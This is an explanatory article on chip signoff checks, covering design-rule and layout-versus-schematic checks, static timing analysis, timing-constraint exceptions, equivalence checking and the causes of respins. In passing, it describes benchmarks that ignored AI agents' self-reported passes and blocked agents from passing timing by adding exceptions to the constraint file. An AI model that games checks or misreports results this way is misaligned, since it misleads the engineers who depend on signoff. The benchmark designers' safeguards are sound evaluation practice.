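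An arrangement can also leave too little space for wires elsewhere. If the only direct path between two groups of gates is a channel 4 µm wide, and wires repeat every 80 nm, one metal layer has room for 50 wires. If 70 have to cross on that layer, the router must send 20 another way. It can often find longer routes, and the standard-cell placer can help by spreading the gates out. Both checks may then pass, although the longer wires slow the signals. If there is no other route, violations remain.

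Routers are designed to avoid violations as they draw, and they repair many of the remaining ones afterwards, but not all. Liu and colleagues ran the repair function of Innovus, a commercial layout tool from Cadence, on five designs. It reduced violations from 34 to 22 on the smallest design and from 9,395 to 2,750 on the largest. Engineers or AI agents must deal with the rest before tape-out.

Neither check uses the reason for a macro's position. DRC uses the shapes and the rule file, and LVS uses the shapes, the netlist and instructions for recognising devices. The same layout therefore gets the same result whether an engineer or AlphaChip placed the macros. If a 36 nm gap breaks the spacing rule, it is a violation even when an engineer can justify it, and the engineer has to repair it or ask the foundry for a waiver.

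*Weave* (2026) relies on this independence in a program that draws circuit diagrams from netlists. The program tries several drawing methods in turn, compares each diagram's connections with the netlist, and keeps the first diagram that matches exactly. Li and colleagues likewise ran DRC and LVS on their agents' submitted layouts with their own reference files, and ignored the agents' own reports of passing when scoring them.

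## Checking timing

A layout can pass DRC and LVS and still be too slow. Static timing analysis calculates whether signals arrive in time on every path through the circuit, without simulating any inputs. Before engineers had such tools, they guessed which paths were slowest, wrote test inputs to exercise them and measured how fast the finished chips would run.

### Setup and hold

Most digital circuits work in step with a clock signal. Each time it rises, storage elements called flip-flops copy their inputs to their outputs, then hold those values until the next rise. In between, a signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through gates and wires, and reach another. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two constraints on its arrival. The data must be stable for a short setup time before the clock rises and for a short hold time afterwards. Otherwise the flip-flop may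 store the wrong value.

Let T be the clock period, t_cq the delay from the clock edge to the first flip-flop's output, and d_max and d_min the longest and shortest delays through the gates and wires. Let s be the skew, which is how much later the clock reaches the second flip-flop than the first. The constraints are then:

setup: t_cq + d_max + t_setup ≤ T + s

hold: t_cq + d_min ≥ t_hold + s

The setup constraint requires a signal that leaves one flip-flop on a clock edge to reach the second flip-flop before the next edge. The hold constraint requires the signal not to arrive until the second flip-flop has finished reading the old value. Suppose a wire with a delay of 0.01 ns joins the two flip-flops directly, t_cq is 0.10 ns, the hold time is 0.03 ns, and the clock reaches the second flip-flop 0.10 ns late. The new value arrives at 0.11 ns, but the old one must stay until 0.13 ns, so the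 hold check fails by 0.02 ns.

A chip with a setup violation may still work with a slower clock. Slowing the clock doesn't fix a hold violation, because the hold constraint doesn't depend on the clock period T. Designers usually fix hold violations by adding buffers to delay the signal, which they can only do before the chip is manufactured.

### From shapes to delays

An extraction tool first calculates the resistance and capacitance of every wire from its shape and surroundings. The Elmore delay, a common estimate of a wire's delay, is RC/2 for a uniform wire with total resistance R and total capacitance C, ignoring the gates at its ends. A wire with 1,000 ohms and 200 femtofarads has a delay of 0.1 ns. Doubling its length doubles both R and C, so the delay rises to 0.4 ns. Layout tools therefore break up long wires with buffers, and a macro placed far from the logic it connects to can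 easily cause a timing violation.

Gate delays come from tables that the standard-cell supplier computed in advance. *GAP-LA* (2025) uses the common two-dimensional kind, where delay depends on the capacitance the gate drives and on how quickly its input changes. Macros come with timing tables too.

The tools' estimates of wire delay before layout are often too low. Wang and colleagues asked AI agents to rewrite 30 circuits that were too slow. The agents could run a timing analysis before layout, but their designs were judged only on the finished layout. Many designs that seemed to meet timing before layout failed afterwards. The best agent, which ran the older model GPT-5.4, succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

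According to Parallax Software's *Parallax Static Timing Analyzer*, the open-source tool OpenSTA checks timing using the netlist, the cell library, the extracted resistances and capacitances (or delays already calculated from them), and a file of constraints from the engineers.

### Arrival times and slack

The tool represents the circuit as a graph in which each pin is a point and each delay through a gate or wire is an arrow from one pin to another. Paths end at flip-flops, so a loop that passes through a flip-flop does not form a cycle in the graph. The tool can then put the pins in topological order, with each pin after all the pins that feed it.

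It works through the pins in this order and calculates the latest time at which a signal can arrive at each one. If d(u, v) is the delay from pin u to pin v, the arrival time at v is:

AT(v) = max over every u that feeds v of [AT(u) + d(u, v)]

Suppose signals reach a gate's two inputs at 0.40 and 0.55 ns, and the gate takes 0.05 ns from either input. For the setup check, the output's arrival time is 0.60 ns. The tool can discard the earlier signal because both signals face the same delays from there on, so the earlier one stays earlier. For the hold check, the tool uses the earliest arrival instead.

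A second pass runs backwards from the endpoints and calculates the latest permissible arrival, or required time. At a flip-flop's input, this is T + s − t_setup. At any earlier pin u, it is:

RAT(u) = min over every v that u feeds of [RAT(v) − d(u, v)]

*Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) gives these two rules as the textbook form of the method, with slack as the difference between the two times:

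slack(v) = RAT(v) − AT(v)

Slack is time to spare, and negative slack means the signal is late. Engineers summarise a layout's timing by its worst slack (WNS) and the sum of the negative slacks at all endpoints (TNS). If three endpoints have slacks of +0.20, −0.05 and −0.02 ns, WNS is −0.05 ns and TNS is −0.07 ns.

The tool covers every path without listing them all. Each pass uses every arrow once, so the running time grows with the size of the graph, while the number of paths can grow much faster. If a signal splits into two branches that rejoin, and this happens 30 times in a row, the graph has 120 arrows, four for each split, but more than a billion (2^30) paths.

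### The effect of moving a macro

For example, a path starts at a flip-flop, passes through several gates and ends at one of a memory's address pins. The memory reads its address on the clock edge, so the pin has a setup time just as a flip-flop's input does. The clock period is 1.00 ns, the setup time is 0.05 ns, and the clock reaches both ends at the same moment. A placer then moves the memory, which lengthens the wires.

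| Time in ns | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-to-output delay | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gates | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Wires | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Arrival time | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Required time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slack | +0.20 | −0.05 |

As with DRC and LVS, the result does not depend on why the placer moved the memory or whether the move improved the layout overall. The new position may have shortened a hundred other wires, and the engineers may prefer to keep it and use stronger gates on this path.

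With this slack, the path would work only at clock periods of 1.05 ns or longer, which limits it to about 952 MHz instead of 1,000 MHz. The same layout would pass with a target of 950 MHz, so the clock target determines how much of a layout's speed counts as correctness and how much as quality.

Real reports list the same quantities line by line. In an example from VLSIDA's *Reporting Timing*, the clock takes 0.68 ns to reach a flip-flop, the flip-flop takes 0.72 ns, and an output buffer takes 0.34 ns, so the signal leaves the block at 1.74 ns. The required time is 7.75 ns, so the slack is 6.01 ns.

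*LATCH* (Gu, Youngman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this separation between choosing a change and measuring its effect. Language models chose ways to speed up finished layouts for FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. A conventional program then made each change and measured the timing again. The models picked from recipes that engineers had written in some runs and gave their own commands in others. Over 2,421 attempts with recipes, the largest total gain came from improving the placement of logic around large fixed blocks such as memories.

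Gu and colleagues also tested whether each changed circuit still worked. Recipes passed in 98.2% of attempts, but procedures the models constructed themselves passed in only 17.9%. Timing analysis could not have replaced this test, because a fast path has good slack even if it runs through the wrong gates.

### Corners and margins

The worked example uses a single number for each delay, but delays on real chips vary. Manufacturing leaves some chips with slower transistors than others, the supply voltage drops when the chip is busy, and the temperature changes. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at several corners, which are extreme combinations of manufacturing process, voltage and temperature. Setup violations are most likely when delays are longest, and hold violations when they are shortest.

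If the figures in the example describe typical conditions, a slow corner might make the gate and flip-flop delays and the setup time 30% longer, and the wire delays 10% longer. Before the memory moves, the arrival time would then be 0.915 ns and the required time 0.935 ns, so the slack would fall from 0.20 to 0.02 ns.

The worst corner is often unclear. Kahng (2015) explains in *New Game, New Goal Posts* that heat slows gates at high supply voltages but speeds them up at low ones. Near the voltage where the effect reverses, engineers have to check both hot and cold temperatures. Voltage also affects gates more than wires. Raising the supply from 0.7 to 1.2 volts in a 20 nm process might halve a gate's delay but reduce a wire's by only about 2%, so the slowest path may be one with long wires at one voltage and one with many gates at another. Wires also have their own corners, since the factory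 may print each metal layer slightly too thick or too thin. A large chip with several operating modes can have hundreds of combinations of modes and corners, and a central team normally chooses which to check. If the team leaves out a combination that matters, a layout can pass and then fail in use.

Corners treat the whole chip as slow or fast, but gates on the same chip also differ in speed. Tools allow for this on-chip variation by adding a margin to each delay. In the example, a 5% margin on the 0.75 ns arrival time would add 0.0375 ns and reduce the slack from 0.20 to about 0.16 ns.

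A fixed percentage is too cautious for long paths, because random differences partly cancel out. Suppose a path has 16 gates, each with a standard deviation of 2 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). If every gate were three standard deviations slow, the path would be 16 × 6 = 96 picoseconds slower than average. But if the variations are independent, the path's standard deviation is √16 × 2 = 8 picoseconds, so three standard deviations is only 24 picoseconds. Newer methods add up the variation in this way, with separate figures for each type of gate or even for each load and input speed.

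The clock network needs a correction in the other direction. For a setup check, the tool assumes the clock reaches the first flip-flop late and the second one early. If the two clock paths share their first few buffers, this assumption treats those buffers as both slow and fast, so the tool adds the difference between their slow and fast delays back to the slack.

Neighbouring wires also affect each other's timing. Suppose a wire has 60 femtofarads of capacitance to its fixed surroundings and 40 to a neighbour. If the neighbour switches in the opposite direction at the same time, the 40 counts roughly twice, and the wire behaves as if it had about 140 instead of 100. If both switch in the same direction, it behaves as if it had about 60. The tool calculates when each wire could switch and assumes the harmful case wherever the times overlap.

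Engineers add a flat margin for effects that the timing checks don't model, such as small irregularities in the clock. Kahng says these margins exist to "model what cannot be modeled", and that reducing them is an open challenge. Larger margins make failures less likely, but they force designers to use bigger gates and more power.

### Deliberate pessimism

A gate's delay depends on how quickly its input changes, so signals that reach the same pin can have different delays afterwards. Keeping only the latest arrival at each pin ignores this difference. If a fast-changing signal and a slow-changing one enter the same gate, the next gate might take 0.14 ns for the fast one and 0.20 ns for the slow one. Graph-based analysis, the quick method described above, uses 0.20 ns for both. This is safe, but it may overestimate a path's delay.

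Path-based analysis recalculates the delays for one path at a time, using the signal that actually travels along it. *Using Machine Learning to Predict Path-Based Slack from Graph-Based Timing Analysis* (Kahng, Mallappa and Saul, 2018) compared it with graph-based analysis on a processor design with about a million components and a clock period of 1.2 ns. On one path, the path-based arrival time was 1.693 ns, 0.11 ns earlier than the graph-based time of 1.803 ns. But exhaustive path-based analysis took up to 150 times as long, because the number of paths grows exponentially.

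Engineers therefore tend to use the graph-based method while a layout still has many violations, then recheck the paths that fail. The 0.05 ns violation in the worked example might disappear when rechecked. By then, as Kahng and colleagues point out, the layout tools may already have used extra area and power to fix violations that weren't real.

Static analysis also ignores what the gates compute, so it can report a path that no signal ever takes. Suppose a signal can take one slow branch only when a control wire is 1, and a later slow branch only when the same wire is 0. No signal takes both branches within one cycle, but the tool adds their delays. *Fine-grained Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits in Answer Set Programming* (2025) gives an example circuit with a calculated maximum delay of 12 units, along a path that no sequence of inputs can activate.

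All these errors cause false alarms, which make the check less complete but not unsound. Other errors can make it miss real violations. Standard delay tables, for example, assume that only one input of a gate changes at a time. Kahng simulated a two-input gate in a 28 nm process and found that when both inputs changed together, the delay could fall by about half in one direction and rise by more than 10% in the other. The shorter delay matters for the hold check, because a signal can arrive earlier than the tool calculates. Engineers add extra margin to cover such gaps, so the soundness of timing signoff depends partly on their judgement and experience.

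### What the engineers must supply

The layout does not contain the clock rate or the arrival times of signals from outside the block. Engineers write these in a constraint file, which is the specification for the timing check. The file defines each clock, including any that the circuit derives from another clock, for example by halving its rate.

The timing constraints also include input and output delays, which are the parts of the clock cycle set aside for circuits outside the block. The brief for Krishna and colleagues' autonomously designed processor set a target of 1.6 GHz, a period of 0.625 ns. The agent had to assume that inputs arrive 70% of the way through the cycle, which leaves about 0.19 ns for any logic between an input and the first flip-flop. Outputs had to be ready after 20% of the cycle, or 0.125 ns. The finished layout met timing at 1.48 GHz, short of the target. If signals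 from the surrounding chip arrived later than assumed, the processor could fail even at that speed.

The constraint file also lists exceptions to the rule that every signal has one clock cycle to arrive. A false-path exception makes the tool ignore a path, because no signal can take it or because its timing doesn't matter. A multicycle exception gives the signal more cycles, for instance when the circuit reads a slow multiplier's result only every third cycle. Engineers can also declare two clocks asynchronous, which removes all paths between them from the analysis.

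Leaving out a valid exception wastes some effort and area, because the tools try to speed up a path that doesn't need it. A wrong exception is more dangerous. SemiWiki warns that it can produce chips that seem to pass every check but don't work, and VLSIDA's *STA Timing Constraints* advises using exceptions sparingly for the same reason.

### How a wrong exception hides a late path

Suppose the memory in the worked example has some pins that the factory uses only for testing, at a much slower clock rate. An engineer wants the tool to ignore paths to these pins but writes an exception for every path that ends at the memory, including the path to the address pin. The mistake does no harm at first, because the address pin's path has 0.20 ns to spare.

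After the placer moves the memory, the signal arrives at 1.00 ns, 0.05 ns too late. The tool no longer checks this path, so if every other path has positive slack, it reports that the layout meets timing. The memory may then read or write the wrong address. DRC and LVS can't detect the problem because the wire follows the design rules and connects the right pins.

A mistaken two-cycle exception would have a similar effect. The required time would become 2.00 − 0.05 = 1.95 ns, and the tool would report a slack of +0.95 ns.

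Layout tools that optimise timing read the same constraint file, so they do not try to keep an excluded path short. They may even lengthen it to make room for others. If the wire delay rose to 0.90 ns, the signal would be 0.40 ns late and the report would still show no violation. A new placer can therefore turn an old mistake in the constraints into a timing failure by putting a memory where no earlier layout did.

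Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) describes a mistake of this kind. A synchroniser is a chain of flip-flops that makes a signal safe to use when it arrives from a part of the chip with an unrelated clock. The path into the first flip-flop needs an exception, but the paths between the flip-flops do not. An engineer who puts a wildcard in place of the first flip-flop's name excludes all of these paths from the timing check. Intel says this mistake is common and can cause intermittent failures.

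*GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification*, by Telang, Sharma and colleagues at Samsung and Cadence, says that timing tools have no built-in way to tell whether a constraint is right. The engineers test exceptions by simulating the hardware description. On a path that the constraint file declares false, the simulator inserts an unknown value and checks whether it affects the destination. On a multicycle path, it adds the permitted delay and checks whether the circuit still works. On projects where timing problems had already reached manufactured chips, this method found that definitions of derived clocks were missing and that related clocks had been wrongly declared asynchronous. Like other testing, simulation can still miss a wrong exception.

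In DeepChip's *ESNUG 558 Item 11* (2016), an employee of Real Intent, which sells checking software, reports that wrong timing exceptions had forced customers to pay for new masks and manufacture their chips again. In its commentary on a 2026 industry survey, Siemens still lists clocking and timing among the reported causes of repeat manufacturing.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the AI agents could submit only a new hardware description. The researchers then reran the whole flow in a clean environment with the original constraints, so the agents could not get a pass by adding exceptions to the constraint file.

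## Checking that the logic has not changed

A macro placer outputs only positions and orientations, so it can move a memory to another corner of a block without changing the netlist or what the circuit computes. Engineers still check the logic before tape-out because other tools that run around and after placement edit the netlist.

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. Before tape-out, it usually compares the designers' hardware description with the final netlist. LVS checks that the drawn shapes match that netlist, so a layout that passes both checks implements the logic the designers described.

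### How layout tools edit the netlist

During placement, OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, automatically repairs long wires and overloaded gates. After clock-tree synthesis, engineers run another command to repair late paths. According to OpenROAD's *Gate Resizer*, this command can insert or remove buffers, resize gates, clone a gate so that each copy drives fewer others, and swap a gate's input pins. Another option restructures the logic during floorplanning to save area or time.

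Any of these edits can change the logic by mistake. Suppose a single gate computes a(b + c), where + means "or" and letters side by side mean "and". If b arrives late, the tool can swap b and c to give b the faster pin, because b + c equals c + b. Swapping a and b would change the function to b(a + c), which gives 0 instead of 1 when a and c are 1 and b is 0. Neither LVS nor timing analysis would catch this mistake.

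Developers design these tools to preserve the logic, but errors can still occur. The slides *Robust latch mapping for combinational equivalence checking* list bugs in synthesis tools, problems in passing designs between tools, and manual edits as sources. The engineering company eInfochips reports that manual fixes and late timing changes sometimes break the logic just before tape-out, when engineers have little time for repairs.

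Macro positions affect which edits the tools make. A placement with longer wires needs more buffers, so two placers can start from the same netlist and end with different ones. Both final netlists have to match the same hardware description.

OpenROAD's flow includes an optional equivalence check that tests whether timing repairs have changed the logic. *global LEC check* (nanocoh, May 2026) proposed extending it to compare the netlist from synthesis with the final one, which would cover all the edits in between.

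### Turning two circuits into one question

A circuit's outputs can depend on every input it has received since it was switched on, which makes two circuits hard to compare. The usual method avoids this problem by cutting both circuits at their storage elements. The tool matches each flip-flop in one circuit with a flip-flop in the other, often by name. It then treats the flip-flops' outputs as inputs to the logic between them, and compares the signals that this logic sends to each matched pair. It can treat a memory's pins the same way, without analyzing the memory's internal circuitry.

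If all the matched outputs compute the same functions, two circuits that start with the same stored values will have the same values after one clock tick, and so after every later tick. The tool therefore only has to compare logic without memory, which is called combinational equivalence checking.

To compare the logic, the tool joins the two circuits into a single one, a miter. Both halves receive the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, joins each pair of matched outputs, and an OR gate combines the results. If f₁ to fₙ are the functions in one circuit and g₁ to gₙ those in the other, the miter computes:

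m(x) = (f₁(x) ⊕ g₁(x)) + … + (fₙ(x) ⊕ gₙ(x))

The circuits are equivalent if m(x) is 0 for every input x. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, describe how to test this with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true or false values of variables that make a formula true. The solver looks for an input that makes m equal to 1. If none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns one as a counterexample, which engineers can use to find the mistake.

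A tool might replace the logic ab + ac with a(b + c), which needs two gates instead of three. A faulty edit that swapped AND and OR would give a + bc.

| a | b | c | ab + ac | a(b + c) | a + bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
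| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two formulas agree in every row, so the solver finds no input that makes their miter 1. The faulty version differs from the original in two rows, and the solver needs to find only one of them, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.

For logic with 64 inputs, the table would have 2^64 rows, and a computer testing a billion rows a second would need about 585 years. Random tests are quick, but if an edit changes the result only when all 32 bits of a number are 1, each test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of revealing it. A SAT solver can rule out a difference in many rows at once. In the example, when a is 0, both ab + ac and a(b + c) are 0 whatever b and c are, so the two expressions agree in half the rows.

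### Why the problem is usually manageable

Combinational equivalence checking is coNP-complete. Anyone can confirm that two circuits differ by running both on an input that gives different outputs, but no known type of proof that two circuits are equivalent is always short. As with macro placement, most theorists believe no method is fast in every case.

Real pairs of circuits are usually much easier than the worst case, because one comes from the other through many small edits. Most wires inside one circuit therefore have a counterpart in the other that always carries the same value. SAT sweeping, which *SMT-Sweep* (2025) summarises, uses these shared points to simplify the miter:

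1. The tool merges gates of the same type that have the same inputs.
2. It simulates the miter on random inputs and groups wires that have had the same value every time.
3. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, it asks a SAT solver whether two wires in a group can ever differ.
4. If they can't, it merges them. If they can, it adds the counterexample to the simulation, which may split other groups too.

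Suppose one circuit computes ab + ac and the other a(b + c), and each result then passes through the same 500 gates. The solver only has to prove that the two formulas are equivalent. Once the tool has merged their outputs, each remaining gate has the same inputs as its counterpart in the other circuit, so the tool can merge each pair without using the solver again.

Many of the tool's guesses are wrong. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which more than 90% of solver calls during sweeping ended in a counterexample. Mishchenko and colleagues make better use of each counterexample by flipping its bits one at a time and simulating the results. This roughly halved the number of calls that ended in a counterexample in cases where those calls took most of the time.

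Earlier tools relied on binary decision diagrams. A diagram tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order, with a branch for 0 and a branch for 1, until it reaches the function's value. Once the tool has merged identical parts and removed unnecessary tests, each function has exactly one diagram for that order, so equivalent circuits have identical diagrams. The diagram for ab + ac first tests a. If a is 0, the value is 0. Otherwise it tests b, and then c if b is 0. The formula a(b + c) is equivalent and has the same diagram. The formula a + bc is a different function, and in its diagram the branch for a = 1 leads directly to the value 1.

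These diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They were common before 2000 but need too much memory for large arithmetic circuits, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. Biere (2024) says that SAT sweeping has mostly replaced sweeping with decision diagrams.

Multipliers are still difficult for SAT solvers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that modern solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equivalent. A different method did so in four minutes. It gives each input a probability, chosen so that different functions always have different output probabilities, and compares the exact output probabilities. The original version of this method needs 2^N bits per wire for a circuit with N inputs, which is about half a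 gigabyte per wire for the 32 inputs of a 16-bit multiplier.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined this method with SAT sweeping. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, their program proved equivalence in 23 more cases than the checker in ABC, a widely used academic tool. Beame and Liew showed in *Toward Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* that many properties of common multipliers have short proofs, contrary to an earlier conjecture. For those properties, the difficulty is therefore in finding the proof.

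A commercial tool may stop comparing some outputs before it reaches a result. It reports these comparisons as aborted, and engineers can rerun them with a higher effort setting. An aborted comparison does not count as a pass, even if the tool found no difference.

### When storage elements move

Some optimisations, known as retiming, move the flip-flops. Suppose flip-flops a and b store the inputs x and y, and an AND gate after them computes the output ab. A tool could move the AND gate in front of the flip-flops, leaving a single flip-flop c that stores xy. This saves a flip-flop and shifts the gate's delay to the previous clock cycle. But c has no counterpart in the original circuit, so a checker that only matches flip-flops one to one can't compare the two circuits.

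Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, use a relation between the stored values, here c = ab. To prove that the circuits are equivalent, the relation must meet three conditions:

- It holds at the start. If all three flip-flops start at 0, it does. If c started at 1, the first outputs would differ.
- If it holds before a clock tick, it holds afterwards. After the tick, a is x, b is y and c is xy, so c still equals ab.
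- It guarantees that the outputs agree. One circuit outputs ab and the other outputs c.

Checking a proposed relation of this kind is coNP-complete, like the combinational problem. Deciding in general whether two circuits with different storage elements are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder. Seufert and Scholl's program generates candidate relations by simulating both circuits, then discards the wrong ones and adds missing facts. It proved equivalence for every retimed circuit in their main test set, but did not finish on a few whose logic had been changed further.

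The combinational check can also reject a correct edit that leaves the flip-flops in place. If two flip-flops p and q are never both 1, a tool can safely replace p + q with p ⊕ q. The check still reports a difference at p = q = 1, because it tests every combination of stored values, including those that never occur. Marakkalage, Quayle and colleagues, who developed an industrial flow that uses such edits, say most companies stick to combinational optimisation and checking. The open-source checker in keplertech's *kepler-formal* requires the storage elements and their names to stay the same.

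### Proofs that a smaller program can check

An equivalence checker that uses all these methods is a complicated program, and a bug in it could let a faulty netlist pass. In *On Resolution Proofs for Combinational Equivalence* (2007), Chatterjee, Mishchenko and colleagues therefore modified a checker so that whenever it reports that two circuits are equivalent, it also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check.

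The solver works on clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output z, the clauses are:

(¬z ∨ a) ∧ (¬z ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ z)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Another clause requires the miter's output to be 1. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) explains that a solver's proof that no solution exists is a list of additional clauses ending in the empty clause, which contains no conditions and so can never be true.

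For ab + ac and a(b + c), a proof needs only four lines:

1. a
2. ¬b
3. ¬c
4. the empty clause

The proof checker tests each line by assuming the opposite and following the direct consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For the first line, it assumes that a is 0. Both outputs are then 0, but the miter requires them to differ, so a must be 1. If b were also 1, both outputs would be 1, so b must be 0, and c must be 0 for the same reason. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both outputs are 0, so no input can make them differ. If the solver gave the same proof for ab + ac and a + bc, the checker would reject the first line, because those outputs differ when a is 0 and both b and c are 1.

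A modern equivalence checker simplifies the miter before using the solver, so a proof about the simplified miter would not cover the original. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the tool can still produce a single proof for the whole miter. Biere and colleagues instead gave the whole miter to a SAT solver with sweeping built in. They tested it on 341 circuits, each paired with an optimised version. The solver proved 335 pairs equivalent while recording its proofs, and a separate program confirmed 331 of those proofs within the test's limits.

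For retimed circuits, the relation between the stored values can serve as the certificate. Seufert and Scholl's program sometimes retimes both circuits to simplify the problem, then translates the relation back to the original circuits, so the user does not have to trust the program's retiming. A separate checker confirmed all but three of the certificates in less than 10 seconds each, and the slowest took about seven and a half minutes.

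SAT competitions have required certificates for almost a decade, according to Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025). Certificates make it possible to use a solver that nobody has examined. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. Formally verified checkers confirmed the answers. Including checking time, the new solvers were on average about five times as fast as the best of four earlier competition winners on each family. A general solver built from more than a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

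Checking is also becoming practical for solvers that run on many machines. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a research group's announcement, describes a formally verified program that checks such a solver's proof while the solver runs. The program adds less than 20% to the running time compared with an unverified checker. The group has also developed a version of SAT sweeping that runs on hundreds of processor cores.

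A proof of this kind covers only the formula, so users still have to trust the program that translated the circuits into it. If that program mistakenly put the same netlist into both halves of the miter, the solver would still produce a valid proof, but the proof would not be evidence about the other netlist. The descriptions of what each standard cell computes must also be correct.

These methods normally require access to both circuits, but a supplier may want to keep its circuit secret. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) proposes a proof of equivalence that would convince a buyer without revealing the circuit.

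### The same function, right or wrong

Equivalence checking shows that a netlist computes the same function as an earlier description, whether or not that function is the right one. If the designers wrote a + bc when they needed ab + ac, a netlist that computes a + bc passes. If an engineer notices the mistake and corrects only the netlist, the check fails.

Finding errors in the original description is a separate task that needs its own specification. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof, with some caveats, that the hardware description of Ibex, an open-source processor core, matches the published specification of the RISC-V instruction set. The proof runs in under 45 minutes on a good machine.

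## What a passed signoff leaves open

A layout can pass DRC, LVS, timing analysis and equivalence checking and still produce a chip that doesn't work. The argument for trusting a checked design has four premises: the specification states the required properties, the check reads only the design and the specification, the check is sound, and the maker can't alter the check or the specification. Each premise has weak points on real chips, and engineers have a reply to each, though some replies are better than others.

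### Respins and missing requirements

If a manufactured chip has a fault that software can't work around, the company has to correct the design, pay for new masks and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the cost of a 3 nm mask set at tens of millions of dollars.

Respins are very common. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey that the design-software company ran with Wilson Research Group, had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, which produce chips with a fixed design. Only 5% of the IC/ASIC respondents (16 people, if all 320 answered) reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version could go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, according to the company's announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional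 Verification Study* (2026).

For most of the past 20 years, the figure was about 30%, and in 2022 it was 24%, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2022). The older figures are hard to compare with the new ones because the company changed how it finds participants. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the company used to recruit from industry lists, but since 2024 a sample provider has found and screened participants. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. This difference may explain part of the latest fall.

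Many respins have causes that no layout check addresses, so the 5% and the other 95% are not signoff's success and failure rates. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the top five causes from the 2022 survey, in order, as logic or functional flaws, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. It reports that about half of the failures involved logic or functional flaws. Respondents could name several causes for one respin.

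Suppose two units on a chip can write to the same memory, and the designers forget the case where both write in the same clock cycle, so one value is lost. The hardware description, the netlist and the shapes all contain this mistake, so equivalence checking and LVS both pass. Timing analysis passes too, because the signals still arrive on time.

Many such flaws begin with the written requirements. Engineers often complain about changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications, according to Siemens EDA's report on the 2022 survey. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey were due to design errors caused by specification changes. Requirements that span several teams can also be missed. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can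 fail even when every block is correct and every formal property passes, because hardware, firmware and power management can interact in ways that nobody wrote down.

But some respins have causes that signoff is supposed to catch. In an earlier edition of the survey, Siemens attributed falling first-silicon success to paths that were too fast or too slow, voltage drops in the power wiring, and problems in circuits that mix analog and digital parts. Functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. The 2026 announcement again lists power, clocking and timing among the causes, along with firmware, safety and security. It gives no percentages, so it is unclear what share of respins involved a fault that signoff should have caught.

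Siemens EDA also sells verification tools, so it benefits if chip companies worry about respins. Harry Foster, who wrote the survey, ended an article on the 2024 results by recommending one of the company's products. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but other estimates would be useful.

Engineers reply that they check functional correctness separately, before and during layout, using simulation, emulation on special hardware, and sometimes proofs like the one for the Ibex processor. They also expect to find some faults in the first chips. According to Schirrmeister, some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Designers often leave spare gates in the layout so a small repair needs new masks only for the metal layers. A macro placer does not affect most of these faults, because they are in the hardware description before placement starts.

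### Hotspots and ageing

Signoff largely follows the principle that a check should use only the design and the specification. But the customer receives a chip, not the design file, so every check relies on a model of how the factory prints shapes or how transistors behave, and these models are incomplete.

A hotspot is a place where the drawn shapes follow every design rule but the factory prints them badly, so a wire becomes too thin or touches its neighbour. Most rules limit the distance between a few edges, but how a shape prints depends on everything within several hundred nanometres. Suppose a wire ends with other wires on three sides, each at exactly the minimum distance. The factory might print any one of these gaps reliably on its own, but not all three together.

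Engineers look for hotspots by simulating how the layout will print, or by searching it for arrangements that have printed badly before. *Standard Cell Library Evaluation with Multiple lithography-compliant verification* (2018) describes a program that places standard cells side by side and runs ordinary DRC, then a pattern-matching check from GlobalFoundries called DRC+. The program lists the errors at the boundaries between cells, where neighbouring shapes can combine into a new arrangement. Pattern matching finds only arrangements already in its pattern library, so a chip with a new kind of hotspot can still pass.

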